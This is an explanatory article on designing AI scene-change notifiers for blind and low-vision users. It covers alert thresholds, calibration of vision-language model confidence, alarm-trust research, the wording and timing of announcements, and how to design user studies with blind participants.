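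The harm from a missed change depends largely on what else would have revealed it. Missing a box on the pavement does little harm if the cane finds it, but missing a branch at head height can injure someone. The harm also depends on how much the user relies on the notifier. Someone who has learned to take silence as a sign that nothing has changed may walk faster or sweep the cane less carefully than someone without a notifier, who expects surprises. A better notifier could therefore miss fewer changes but make each miss more harmful.

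### The threshold rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a change is real, given everything the system knows. Let $C_{FA}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. If the system speaks, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, so speaking costs $(1-p)C_{FA}$ on average. If it stays silent, it misses a real change with probability $p$, so silence costs $pC_M$ on average. Speaking is the cheaper choice when

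$$(1-p)\,C_{FA} < p\,C_M$$

Moving everything that contains $p$ to one side gives the alert threshold:

$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_M}$$

The threshold for sending a notification depends only on how harmful a missed change is relative to a false alarm, so neither harm has to be measured on its own. A developer can ask users how many needless warnings they would accept to avoid one miss. If the answer is $N$, the system should notify the user when the probability of a change is above $1/(N+1)$.

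The formula includes no penalty for correct announcements. They take some attention, but the developer can account for this by defining $C_M$ as the penalty for missing a real change minus the penalty for listening to a correct announcement about it.

Suppose that missing a new barrier is 20 times as bad as a false alarm about one. The system should then announce a barrier whenever the probability that it is there is above 1/21, or about 0.05, even though the announcement will probably be wrong. At that threshold, there are 20 false alarms for every real barrier, and together they do as much harm as walking into the barrier once. Most announcements would be above the threshold, so they would be right more than 1 time in 21.

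Two adjustments raise the threshold. First, suppose each false alarm makes the user ignore the next real barrier alert one time in ten. This adds a tenth of the harm of a miss, or 2, to the false alarm's own harm of 1, so the threshold becomes 3/23, or 0.13. Second, suppose the harm of a false alarm is still 1, but the user's cane would safely find the barrier three times out of four. The average harm of a miss then falls from 20 to 5, and the threshold becomes 1/6, or 0.17.

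When a price may have changed and a false alarm would be as bad as a missed change, the threshold is 0.5, so the system should announce the price whenever it has more likely changed than not. If the probability of a change is close to 0.5, the system can take another picture before it decides, because the shopper is still standing at the shelf. The delay of a second or two is less harmful than either error.

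Falsely announcing that a crossing signal has changed to walk could send the user into traffic, while missing the change only means waiting for the next walk signal. If stepping into traffic were 1,000 times as bad as waiting, the system should announce the change only when the probability that it is real is at least 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. Even that threshold is too low, since few people would risk being hit by a car to save a thousand short waits. Someone who uses four signals a day would hear about 1,460 announcements a year, of which one or two could be false. Even to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 announcements is false, a tester would need about 3,000 in a row without an error. It is safer for current systems not to announce walk signals at all.

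Missing a change to "don't walk" is more dangerous than announcing one falsely, so the threshold for this alert is low. But a system that announced only this change wouldn't be safe, because the user would take its silence to mean that the walk signal was still on.

In general, a warning to stop or take care needs a low threshold, and an announcement that invites the user to go ahead needs a high one. "The barrier has gone" therefore needs a higher threshold than "A barrier has appeared", even though a system detects both by comparing the same two pictures.

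StateScribe's prompt treats a false alarm as 100 times worse than a miss for every kind of change. Taken literally, this means the system should report a change only if it has at least a 100/101 (about 0.99) probability of being real. That threshold suits a notification that a barrier has gone, but is far too strict for one about a new barrier.

### Why a model's stated confidence may not work as *p*

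The rule needs a reliable estimate of $p$, and the easiest way to get an estimate is to prompt the VLM for a confidence score. StateScribe does this for each change the VLM lists, then filters the list by score.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested the stated confidence of two small models on 100 food photos, each with four possible answers. The photos came in 19 versions, some blurred, compressed, tilted or darkened. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every version. Its accuracy fell from 99% on the clean photos to 22% on the darkest ones, about chance, but its stated confidence on the darkest was still 0.87. A notifier that used this number as $p$ would announce nearly everything at a threshold of 0.5 and nearly nothing at 0.99. The other model, SmolVLM, usually didn't output a number.

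Developers who run a model themselves can instead use the average probability it computes for the words of its answer. For Qwen2-VL, this separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did, though it also failed in the darkest photos. Ferdous therefore recommends checking the quality of the picture before it reaches the model. Both models have only about 2 billion parameters, and some earlier research on language models found that stated confidence was better calibrated, so developers should test both measures on their own model.

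Training a model to state its confidence more accurately may not solve the problem. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on what it has just written about a picture. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B maths problems with pictures, replaced its description of each picture with a different one, and measured its confidence again. The confidence hardly changed in about 40% of cases. This rose to between 82% and 90% for the version of the model from *VL-Calibration* (2026), which is trained to state separate confidence in what it sees and in its reasoning.

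Both models often wrote phrases like "wait" or "let me recheck" while reasoning, but their confidence didn't consistently fall afterwards. Yang and colleagues tested small models on maths, so larger models may do better at detecting moved chairs. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a model which expresses doubt about a blurred sign will give its reading a low confidence score.

A low threshold also can't recover changes that a VLM leaves off its list, because the model gives them no score. StateScribe prompts its model to return an empty list when there is real ambiguity. If the probability of a barrier is 10%, the model will probably leave it out, and the system can't announce it even with a threshold of 0.05. To make that threshold work, the developer would have to ask the model about barriers specifically, for example "How likely is it that something new is blocking the pavement?"

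### Checking the score

To check a score, a developer needs several hundred pairs of pictures from real use, some with changes and some without, each judged by a person. The simplest test is to group the pairs by score and count the real changes in each group. If the score can be used as $p$, about 70% of the pairs with scores near 0.7 should contain the reported change.

A score can pass this test and still not help the system decide which announcements to hold back. If a model is right 90% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.9, its score is perfectly calibrated on average but is the same for real and false changes. The developer should therefore also calculate the AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen real change gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for a score that is no better than chance and 1 for a score that separates the two perfectly.

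Ferdous used the AUROC to measure how well Qwen2-VL's stated confidence and word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. In the photos with the strongest glare, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 and word probabilities 0.91. In the darkest photos, both were below 0.7. The model made only one error on the clean photos, so the even larger gap reported there (0.49 versus 0.92) means little. A developer needs a test that produces enough errors, as well as one with enough photos, to compare the two measures.

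The test pairs should also contain changes about as often as the user's surroundings do. Suppose half of the test pairs contain a change, and a score of 0.9 is right 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1. At home, perhaps one comparison in 100 involves a change, so the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The same evidence then gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. That probability would be high enough to announce a barrier but not a new price.

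If no score passes these tests, a developer can still compare whole settings on labelled recordings by multiplying the number of each error by its cost. Take the earlier invented month with 50 real changes, and suppose they are all of one kind. These are the total costs of a talkative setting, a cautious one and constant silence, with the cheaper error counted as 1:

| Setting | Barrier (a miss costs 20) | Price (equal costs) | Walk signal (a false alarm costs 1,000) |
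|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative: 20 false alarms, 10 misses | 220 | 30 | 20,010 |
| Cautious: 2 false alarms, 25 misses | 502 | 27 | 2,025 |
| Always silent: 50 misses | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

The talkative setting is best for barriers, the cautious one is slightly better for prices, and silence is much the cheapest for walk signals.

### Compliance and reliance

The analysis so far mostly treats announcements one at a time, but users also learn from past errors. Most research on this learning concerns alarms for pilots and other operators. The researcher Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction between compliance with alarms and reliance on their silence in articles from 2001 and 2004.

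Ideally, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and missed changes would reduce only reliance. Someone whose notifier often raises false alarms but never misses a change should doubt its announcements and trust its silence completely.

A user who knows exactly how often silence is correct can still have a false sense of security. In the same invented month, 930 of the talkative setting's 940 silences were correct, or 99%, but the other 10 were missed changes, a fifth of all the real ones.

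### An experiment with unreliable alarms

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people respond separately to false alarms and missed changes. In the study, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range. Most also had an automated aid that spoke in a synthetic voice when it detected that this had happened.

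After practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in 40 of them. One group had no aid and one had a perfect aid. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials, but one aid gave false alarms and the other missed failures. Dixon and colleagues told these two groups which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Average response time to a failure | Sensitivity (higher is better) |
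|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Sensitivity measures how well the students distinguished failures from normal readings. On both measures, the students whose aid raised false alarms did worse than those with no aid, while the students whose aid missed failures did about as well as those with no aid.

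The false alarms reduced compliance. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds when the aid was perfect. They weren't ignoring the true alarms, since they still agreed with 93% of them. Dixon and colleagues think the students were checking the gauge first. Misses did not reduce compliance, and students responded to the miss-prone aid's alarms in 0.37 seconds.

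Surprisingly, false alarms also reduced reliance. The aid that was prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Yet even during those silences, they did worse at the joystick task than students with the perfect aid, which suggests they kept watching the gauge. Perhaps false alarms are easy to notice and make the whole system seem unreliable, including its silence. The frequent alarms may also just have been distracting.

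Other experiments had similar results. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), false alarms affected reliance as well as compliance. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of pilots flying a simulated drone and found that frequent false alarms drew their gaze to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

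There is good evidence that false alarms can damage both kinds of trust, but weaker evidence of how much. The student experiment had only eight people per group, and its error rates were extreme. One aid raised a false alarm in 80% of normal trials, and the other missed 80% of failures. The joystick task also showed no clear advantage for either unreliable aid, since the difference between them could easily be chance.

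### What carries over to blind users

The students could look at the gauge at any time, so misses did little harm. When the miss-prone aid stayed silent during a failure, the students wrongly agreed with it only 5% of the time. A blind pedestrian has a similar backup for a box on the pavement, because the cane will probably find it, but has none for a new price or a sign across the road. So the finding that false alarms do more harm than misses may apply to things the cane can find, but we can't assume it applies to changes the user has no other way to notice.

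The gauge also made false alarms less harmful, because a student who doubted one could check it in about a second. Even that delay would matter to a pedestrian with only two metres' warning, and many blind users can't check that quickly, if at all. The students believed 35% of the false alarms, while blind and low-vision participants in Hong and Kacorri's grocery experiment believed 51% of the wrong names. The tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is what one would expect if checking is harder without sight.

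Some blind users wait for more evidence before acting. In *Accessing Passersby Proxemic Signals through a Head-Worn Camera*, six participants said they combined several of the system's readings instead of relying on one. This helps only if the system gives repeated readings and the user has time to wait.

The students also learned about every error, because the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether their response was right. Blind users seldom find out about misses, so misses should reduce their reliance on a system much less than in the laboratory. A developer who adjusts a system until users stop complaining will therefore tend to leave too many misses.

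### Which errors blind people accept

How much an error matters also depends on where it happens. *Not All Errors are Created Equal* (2016) surveyed 41 blind people about three types of error that an indoor navigation aid might make. They expected to find some errors more acceptable than others, depending on the type of error and the social and physical setting.

Abdolrahmani, Easley and colleagues (2017) examined the role of the setting further in *Embracing Errors*. According to Hong and Kacorri's summary, blind people can manage navigation errors in familiar places, but errors are worse when they embarrass the person in front of bystanders. Alharbi and colleagues give the example of a mislabelled bathroom sign in an unfamiliar building. Walking into the wrong bathroom isn't dangerous, but a notifier should still require high confidence before announcing that the sign on the door has changed.

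In *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, some respondents said they would react to an error by putting the device away without deciding whether it was at fault. They would then miss any changes it could have announced, so a single false alarm could lead to many misses. This is a strong reason to include more than the immediate inconvenience in $C_{FA}$. However, people may react differently to a real error than to an imagined one.

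Two recent studies observed how people with low vision reacted to real errors while walking outdoors with a display that highlights objects such as kerbs and poles. In *NavSight in the Wild*, where 12 people used a phone app for a week, five found false highlights occasionally helpful because they drew attention to possible hazards. One woman used the app in a shopping mall, where it highlighted the aisles as pavements and helped her walk between the shelves.

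Participants worried more about errors that hid a hazard. The app sometimes highlighted a step as part of the pavement, which hid the change in height. This is the same kind of error as a false walk signal, because it encourages the user to go ahead.

In *What to Distinguish and How?* (2026), 13 people walked a 335-metre route with two road crossings while wearing a headset. One woman reached the far side of a crossing and couldn't tell where to step up, because the headset had highlighted neither the kerb nor the ramp. When the headset highlighted a person who wasn't there, the error caused only confusion.

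Both studies suggest that misses are worse than false alarms, the opposite of the result with the students. But a false highlight makes no sound, and people with some sight can often see that it is wrong. In the week-long study, all 12 participants noticed errors by comparing the highlights with what they could see. A spoken false alarm interrupts the listener and may be impossible to check.

False highlights also caused problems. One participant saw the app highlight a drink bottle as a pole while it missed a nearby bench. She and another participant found such inconsistency hard to explain and trusted the app less because of it. The two errors occurred together, so it isn't clear how much each reduced their trust.

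No published study seems to have varied false alarms and misses separately with blind or low-vision users. The evidence that false alarms do more harm than misses comes mainly from sighted people who could look at a gauge. The evidence that misses do more harm comes from people with enough sight to notice a wrong highlight. A blind person who hears that there is a new barrier across the road can't check by sight as both groups could.

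## Wording and timing an announcement

A listener who can't see a change can still judge an announcement about it if the wording includes something to check against memory or common sense. Suppose a blind man is walking towards a bakery whose door sign read "Open" when he passed last Tuesday. Today the notifier's model reads the sign as "Closed", though sunlight on the glass hides part of it. The notifier could deliver this detection in five ways:

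| Form | Announcement | Time to say | What he can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bare claim** | "The bakery is closed." | 1.3 s | Believe it or try the door |
| **Claim with evidence** | "The bakery's door sign now reads Closed. It read Open last Tuesday." | 4 s | Compare it with what he remembers of Tuesday |
| **Hedged claim** | "The bakery may be closed. Glare hides part of the sign." | 3.7 s | Decide whether the door is worth trying |
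| **Request to re-aim** | "Bakery sign unreadable. Point the phone slightly left." | 2.7 s | Get a clearer picture |
| **Silence** | – | 0 s | Nothing, and he will probably assume that the bakery is open |

The times assume three words a second, an ordinary speaking pace. Many blind people listen to synthetic speech much faster.

### Evidence the listener can use

The bare claim is the quickest to hear, but the picture doesn't fully support it. The camera recorded a sign, which bakers sometimes forget to turn round. The version with evidence gives only the two readings, and the man can check one of them against his memory. If he found the bakery shut last Tuesday, he has a reason to doubt the whole announcement.

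Including the evidence for a change also helps listeners catch misreadings. When StateScribe read "Wearables" on one visit and "Nearables" on the next, a bare statement that the sign had changed would have sounded plausible. If the announcement included both readings, most listeners would guess that the system had misread a letter. Similarly, listeners are more likely to doubt "coffee has dropped from 14.50 to 4.50" than "coffee is cheaper".

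In StateScribe's prompts, Chang and colleagues require the model to describe what was there before and what is there now, and they ban vague summaries like "something changed". Change announcements have no word limit, but a description of an unchanged scene should be about 15 words.

Details can also make false announcements convincing. One participant in their user study said that "exact directionality makes me confident to trust the system", but the software works out a direction and distance for every change it reports, real or not. A user can reach out to check for a chair reported half a metre away, but can't easily check for one across a courtyard, so the precise location only makes that claim sound more certain.

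StateScribe's users never hear how confident the model was, because the software doesn't pass the confidence rating to the step that writes the announcement. The prompt for general descriptions forbids mentioning uncertainty or image quality. But the prompt for the final sentences suggests openings like "I see", "I notice" and "It looks", and tells the model not to repeat one. Some listeners may hear doubt in "It looks", although it is there only for variety.

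These openings also take time. "I notice" lasts two-thirds of a second, during which a slow walker covers about 70 centimetres. A hazard announcement would be better if it began with the object and its location ("Barrier, twelve o'clock, three metres") and then added "not there on Monday", so that the user could act before the sentence ends.

### When several answers disagree

A system can also get evidence from more than one model. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested whether blind people notice more errors when they can hear where several AI descriptions of a picture differ. All 15 participants used screen readers regularly and had used AI descriptions before. Nine were totally blind and six had some light perception.

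The researchers chose nine difficult pictures. Three were poor photos, three called for an opinion, and three showed things that models often get wrong, such as maps and graphs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each described every picture three times. Participants then received a single description, a list of all nine descriptions of a picture, or a version that combined them.

Another model made the combined version by splitting the nine descriptions into separate facts, grouping those about the same thing, and joining conflicting ones with "or". A coffee table, for example, might have "a marble or glass or wood top". The model also wrote a short summary of where the descriptions agreed, where they disagreed, and which details appeared in only some of them.

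Each participant used each version for three pictures. They had up to four minutes per picture to name any claims that seemed false, speculative or a matter of opinion.

| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or speculative claims correctly flagged (total) | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims wrongly flagged (total) | 5 | 17 | 13 |
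| Judged reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined version as with one description. Excluding opinions and irrelevant remarks, their flags were also right more often, 88% of the time with the combined version compared with 78% with one description.

However, some of the increase occurs because nine descriptions usually contain more false claims than one. A fairer measure would be the share of false claims that participants caught in each version, as in Hong and Kacorri's grocery experiment.

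The fall in judged reliability was appropriate because the researchers had picked pictures that are hard for models. To show that trust became better calibrated, they would also have needed to include easy pictures, for which trust should have stayed high.

When participants had several descriptions, they based about 95% of their flags on inconsistencies between them. This sometimes misled them. One woman flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. A developer of a change notifier should treat conflicting readings differently from omissions. If one model reads a sign as "Open" and another reads it as "Closed", at least one is wrong, but if only one model mentions the sign, the other may have overlooked it.

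Eleven of the 15 participants liked the summary best, and 13 found the list of nine too much to process. But even the summary is far too long for a live alert, since a shortened example in the paper has about 115 words and would take nearly 40 seconds to speak.

A one-line version would be more practical, such as "Seven of nine answers read Closed. Two read Closing at five." This takes about four seconds to say. Combining the answers requires another model call, which would take about a second at StateScribe's average speed. Even if all nine calls ran at once and none was slow, the whole method would add about five seconds, in which time the user could walk about five metres.

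Some calls would probably be slow. If each of the nine has a 5% chance of a long delay, the chance of at least one long delay is $1-0.95^9$, or 37%. The developer could set a deadline and use whatever answers have arrived by then. Chen and colleagues also expect live video to be difficult, because reading out variations takes time.

The system can also compare two or three answers in the background and mention only a disagreement that matters to the user. For a shopper, "The coffee costs 4.50 or 14.50" is worth waiting a few seconds for. A cyclist can't wait that long, so the system has to use the first answer.

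### Declining to answer

A model should decline to answer when the picture is too poor for any answer. Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, reports on Danish and Scottish research by Karamolegkou and colleagues that tested 13 models as aids for blind people. They put unanswerable questions only to the seven models that accept video, to test whether those models can refrain from answering.

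They wrote 882 questions about 98 videos that blind and low-vision people had filmed. Some questions were about an object's colour, shape or number, some about its position, and some about things the video didn't show. These are the scores out of 100:

| Model | Colour, shape or number | Position | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 78.2 | 63.4 | 7.7 |
| VideoChat-Flash | 72.4 | 64.1 | 9.2 |
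| Qwen2-VL | 71.9 | 58.5 | 12.6 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 68.7 | 63.3 | 17.7 |
| InternVL2.5-MPO | 67.7 | 59.4 | 9.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 61.4 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 56.0 | 49.7 | 13.4 |

LLaVA-Video was the best at describing objects and the worst at declining, so a developer can't infer one skill from the other. Another AI model graded the answers on a three-point scale, so a score of 17.7 doesn't mean that the tested model declined exactly 17.7% of the time. All seven tested models are older open models, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

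The researchers also told the models to report when they didn't have enough information. Some improved only slightly, while others began to decline questions they could have answered. A developer who adds such an instruction should therefore test it on clear pictures as well as poor ones.

StateScribe's model declines by returning an empty list, so the user hears nothing. Anders Søgaard, one of the Danish researchers, told Hildebrandt that systems should signal doubt early enough for people to do something about it. A change notifier would have to do this while the user can still point the camera at the sign.

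An announcement can ask the user to re-aim the camera, and blind users want such help. Participants in *Say It My Way*, a University of Maryland study, got little or no camera guidance from Be My AI. Some of their conversations were long, with up to 21 turns, partly because they needed several attempts to get a usable picture.

Asking the user to adjust the phone after every blurred frame would be exhausting, and nobody should have to do that while crossing a road. The notifier could ask only when the user is standing still and cares about the object it is checking. Otherwise it could stay silent, record that it couldn't check the object, and mention this if the user asks what has changed.

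### How much people want to hear

In the Maryland study's 418 interactions, Be My AI's responses were typically more than ten times as long as what participants had typed or said. Mirchandani (2026) reported in October, in *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand blind users*, that the app often gives lengthy answers instead of the specific information people need.

Be My AI had no setting for length and didn't save preferences, so participants had to add instructions such as "Less detail". In one practice task, the instruction was to look only for the soup box and not mention other items. Participants wanted to switch between short and long answers depending on how rushed they were. They also wanted locations described relative to themselves, not to the edges of the picture.

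In *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2025), eight blind and low-vision people judged descriptions of streets and buildings in South Korea. In the first round, six participants each compared ten pairs of descriptions, with one from a small open model and the other revised by GPT-4o mini. They mostly preferred the small models' versions and found GPT-4o mini's overly cautious or redundant.

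Participants liked an overview followed by details, but disagreed about how much detail was enough. In a second round with four people, two of them from the first, preferences depended on whether a description was accurate, not on whether it included an explicit safety statement. StateScribe's prompt includes an instruction to add a short caution whenever a change involves furniture. A warning such as "be careful" may be unnecessary if the user already knows there is a chair ahead.

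The study had only eight participants, seven of them between 48 and 55, and they judged the descriptions in interviews, not while walking. People who are walking would probably want even less speech.

However, very short descriptions can seem unreliable. When participants in the study by Chen and colleagues had only one description, their most common reason for distrusting a claim was a lack of detail (13 of 24 flags). One woman had thought she would always want something "short and sweet", but changed her mind after hearing the longer versions. A notifier can announce the change briefly, then give the earlier reading, its date and any doubts if the user presses a button.

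### Are hedges worth the extra words?

One objection to hedged claims is that they take longer to hear, which is true mainly when they include an explanation. "The bakery may be closed" is only one word longer than "The bakery is closed", while the sentence about the glare adds two seconds. The other objection is that people ignore hedged claims.

Some evidence suggests that people ignore hedges or find them unclear. In the caption study by MacLeod and colleagues, participants invented stories to fit wrong captions, even though the researchers had explained what the uncertain phrases meant. Chen and colleagues gave participants four options for showing how many answers supported a claim: naming the models, giving a percentage, using phrases like "moderately supported", or leaving the information out. Only two of the 15 participants preferred the phrases, and others called them ambiguous or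 confusing.

But some people notice hedges. Participants who heard a single description made 5 of their 24 flags because of uncertain language. One asked why a description said that something "appears to be" a baseball card and then confidently named the team. Another trusted a description of a graph because it sounded factual and contained no "perhaps", although the description was one of the least accurate in the study. So hedging some claims can make the others sound more reliable than they are.

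A hedge is therefore useful only if it appears more often on false announcements than on correct ones. Suppose 80 of 100 announcements are correct. If the system hedges 15 of the 20 false ones and 15 of the 80 correct ones, its hedged announcements are right half the time and the others 93% of the time. If it hedges 30 at random, both kinds are right about 80% of the time, and the listener learns nothing from the extra words. The tests by Ferdous and by Yang and colleagues suggest that developers can't assume a model's uncertainty estimates will track its errors.

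Warnings with a low alert threshold need hedges. If a system announces barriers that have only a 10% chance of being real, "There is a barrier ahead" will usually be false. "Possible barrier ahead" is accurate and also prompts the user to check with the cane. For signs and prices, naming the alternatives or the part the camera couldn't see helps more than adding "possibly".

### The queue

Even when an announcement is ready, it may have to wait for other speech to finish.

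StateScribe prioritizes answers over changes, and changes over general descriptions. Its queue holds up to three recent changes and descriptions. It discards a description after about six seconds but keeps the changes. Users can interrupt it to ask a question.

Answering the user's questions before announcing changes suits shopping better than walking. A 60-word answer about crisp flavours takes 20 seconds to speak, and a warning about a new obstacle shouldn't wait for it to finish. Warnings about immediate hazards should come first and interrupt any other speech, followed by answers, other changes and general descriptions.

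Keeping every change is also risky. A new price is still useful after ten seconds, but a warning about a chair may come after the user has passed it. Each kind of change needs its own time limit, and the software should check just before speaking that the object is still ahead. The direction can go out of date even faster. If the user turns 60 degrees during a four-second sentence, something at twelve o'clock will be at ten or two by the end. StateScribe's model outputs placeholders for direction and distance, which the software fills in afterwards. A developer could use the same method to add the location at the last moment.

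### Repetition

StateScribe uses similarity scores to avoid repeating general descriptions. It skips a frame that is too similar to the last one it described, and drops a sentence that is too similar to an earlier one. To reduce repeated announcements of changes, it gives the model its recent announcements, but many repeats still occur.

A filter that drops announcements worded like earlier ones could hide a real change. "The coffee now costs 5.50" is almost identical to "The coffee now costs 4.50", but it reports a new price. It would be safer to compare the object, the kind of change and the new value, and to drop the announcement only if all three match an earlier one. Hazards are an exception, because someone who walks back towards a barrier may need to hear about it again.

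Repetition can also create false confidence, because a model can make the same mistake twice. One StateScribe user said that a description seemed accurate "when it matches what it said before".

### Controls, sounds and vibrations

Some of StateScribe's users felt overloaded and wanted more control, especially when they were also using other aids. Users need to choose which categories the system announces and how often it speaks. They also need to be able to stop or repeat an announcement, ask for the evidence behind it, and pause the system. These controls should work with one hand, since the other may be holding a cane. A mode for people in a hurry could announce only hazards.

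Every such control also changes what silence means. Someone who has turned off price alerts, for example, can't assume from silence at the shelf that prices are the same. The system should therefore confirm aloud when the user pauses it or turns off a category and, on request, list what is off.

A vibration doesn't mask the sound of traffic, but a simple buzz conveys little more than "something changed", wording that StateScribe's prompt forbids. A buzz suits changes that can wait, such as a new price, if the user can press a button to hear the details. A hazard needs speech as well, because the user has to know what it is and where it is.

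Sound could also convey doubt without adding words. Chen and colleagues suggest a higher pitch or a softer voice for unreliable claims in live video, though most of their participants thought text already worked well. One participant disliked anything other than text and had struggled to interpret the tone that Seeing AI uses for brightness. A softer voice would also be a poor choice in the street, where even an uncertain warning about a barrier must be audible over traffic.

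## Designing a study with blind participants

A developer has to test a change notifier with blind participants, because whether its wording and thresholds work depends on how blind people respond to them. Chang and colleagues' user study is the fullest test of a change notifier so far, and most of its gaps would be fairly easy to fix.

Nine blind or low-vision people used StateScribe in a shared office, a mock grocery store and an outdoor courtyard. They explored each place, then returned for a second visit. Between visits, researchers made changes that might take days or weeks in everyday life, such as moving a chair or changing price tags. They also made changes during the visits, such as adding a green cup to a table. Participants said aloud what had changed, and a task counted as completed if they described the change accurately.

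| Place | Participants | Changes per person | Tasks | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 9 | 13 | 117 | 82.9% |
| Grocery store | 8 | 13 | 104 | 82.7% |
| Courtyard | 4 | 12 | 48 | 89.6% |

The participants completed 226 of the 269 tasks (84%). On average they rated StateScribe's accuracy at 6.0 and their trust in it at 5.7 (presumably out of 7), although about a quarter of the announcements on their recordings were wrong.

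### The question

Participants in Chang and colleagues' study never looked for changes without StateScribe, so the study can show whether people can find changes with the system, but not whether they find more than they would without it.

The published numbers suggest that this matters. StateScribe's recall on these recordings was 79.1%, so it announced about 213 of the 269 changes, yet participants described 226. At least 13 of their answers must have come from another source, such as touch, remaining sight, the system's replies to their questions, or the sound of a researcher moving something, though errors by the AI scorer could also explain part of the gap. The number from other sources may be much higher, since participants could have noticed some of the announced changes anyway.

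A third question is what people do when the system is wrong. Chang and colleagues scored whether participants described real changes, but not whether they believed false announcements. The recordings contain many false announcements, so someone could still count how often participants accepted one, rejected it or reached out to check.

Participants also knew there would be changes, because finding them was the task. Someone looking for changes will pan the camera and listen closely. At home, the same person might be carrying laundry and not looking for changes at all.

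### Who takes part

Labels such as "blind" and "low vision" are too vague to describe what participants can see. In StateScribe's study, a man listed as having low vision could perceive light and sometimes differences in colour or shade, while a woman listed as legally blind had measurable vision in one eye (between 20/500 and 20/800). Three participants could check details by sight at close range, which probably affected their trust. Only one participant had no light perception, and a data fault ruined his grocery recordings.

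In *Review of Quantitative Empirical Evaluations of Technology for People with Visual Impairments*, Brulé, Tomlinson and colleagues (2020) recommend classifying participants by the World Health Organization's categories of visual impairment and including a table that describes each participant. They reviewed 243 evaluations from 178 papers published between 1988 and 2019. Only 22% reported the age at which participants lost their sight, which affects how people picture a space and which technologies they use. Hong and Kacorri reported this age for their grocery experiment, where it ranged from birth to 55.

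For a change notifier, the table should also list mobility aids and experience with AI. A guide dog may steer its owner around a moved chair without the owner noticing the chair, while a cane user will probably touch it. Regular users of AI descriptions may be warier than newcomers.

Participants' hearing also matters because the system speaks. Six of the 33 people in StateScribe's earlier survey mentioned some hearing loss, but only 2% of the evaluations that Brulé and colleagues reviewed reported any impairment besides vision loss. Participants in those evaluations were also fairly young, with a median age of about 38, whereas 82% of blind people worldwide are over 50.

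Chang and colleagues recruited through prior contacts and participants' recommendations. This is common and often the only practical way, but people who know the researchers may want the system to succeed. Brulé and colleagues cite evidence that participants try to please designers, and that visually impaired participants seem to do this more. It would help to recruit through a local organisation and have someone who didn't build the system conduct the interviews.

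### Why not blindfold sighted people?

Blindfolded sighted volunteers can make a useless device look valuable. This is the best reason not to use them in place of blind participants, even though they are much easier to find and seem equivalent.

Kolarik, Scarfe and colleagues (2017), in *Blindness enhances auditory obstacle circumvention*, asked people to walk around a board 60 centimetres wide and 2 metres high. Ten were sighted and eight had been blind since early childhood, and everyone wore a blindfold. In one condition, they clicked with their mouths and listened for echoes, after at least half an hour of training. In the other, they held an electronic aid that vibrated when the board was within a metre. This is how often they got past the board without touching it:

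| | By ear | With the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted people in blindfolds | 58% | 93% | 35 points |
| Blind people | 88% | 90% | 2 points |

The aid made almost no difference for the blind group, but a researcher who tested only the sighted group would conclude that it prevents most collisions. The blind group's 2-point difference may underestimate how much the aid could help in real life, because participants wore ear defenders while using it and so couldn't combine it with hearing. But the sighted group's 35-point difference mostly reflects how badly sighted people cope when they suddenly can't see.

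The gap was even wider in an experiment where nobody clicked. The blind group got past the board by listening to footsteps and background sound on 69% of trials, compared with 11% for the sighted group.

Sighted people wearing goggles that imitate partial sight can also respond differently to an aid than visually impaired people do. *A novel, wearable, electronic visual aid* tested a belt that helps people walk through a maze. Sighted people made fewer errors with the belt when they wore one of the three types of goggles. Visually impaired people whose field of vision was too small to measure tended to make more errors with it.

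Blindfolded people would also be poor judges of which announcements from a change notifier are redundant. They haven't learned to notice an open door by sound or a box with a cane, so nearly everything the system announces would be news to them. Sighted testers can still check that buttons work and that the app doesn't crash. Brulé and colleagues accept sighted testers for simple actions, but not for devices that support more cognitive tasks, and they consider it crucial to validate the final design with visually impaired people.

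### How many people

Nine participants is normal in this field. The median in the evaluations that Brulé and colleagues reviewed was 12, and the mean was just under 13 in those where all participants were visually impaired. About 14% of evaluations included blindfolded people, and 19 evaluations used sighted people in place of the intended users, mostly in early tests.

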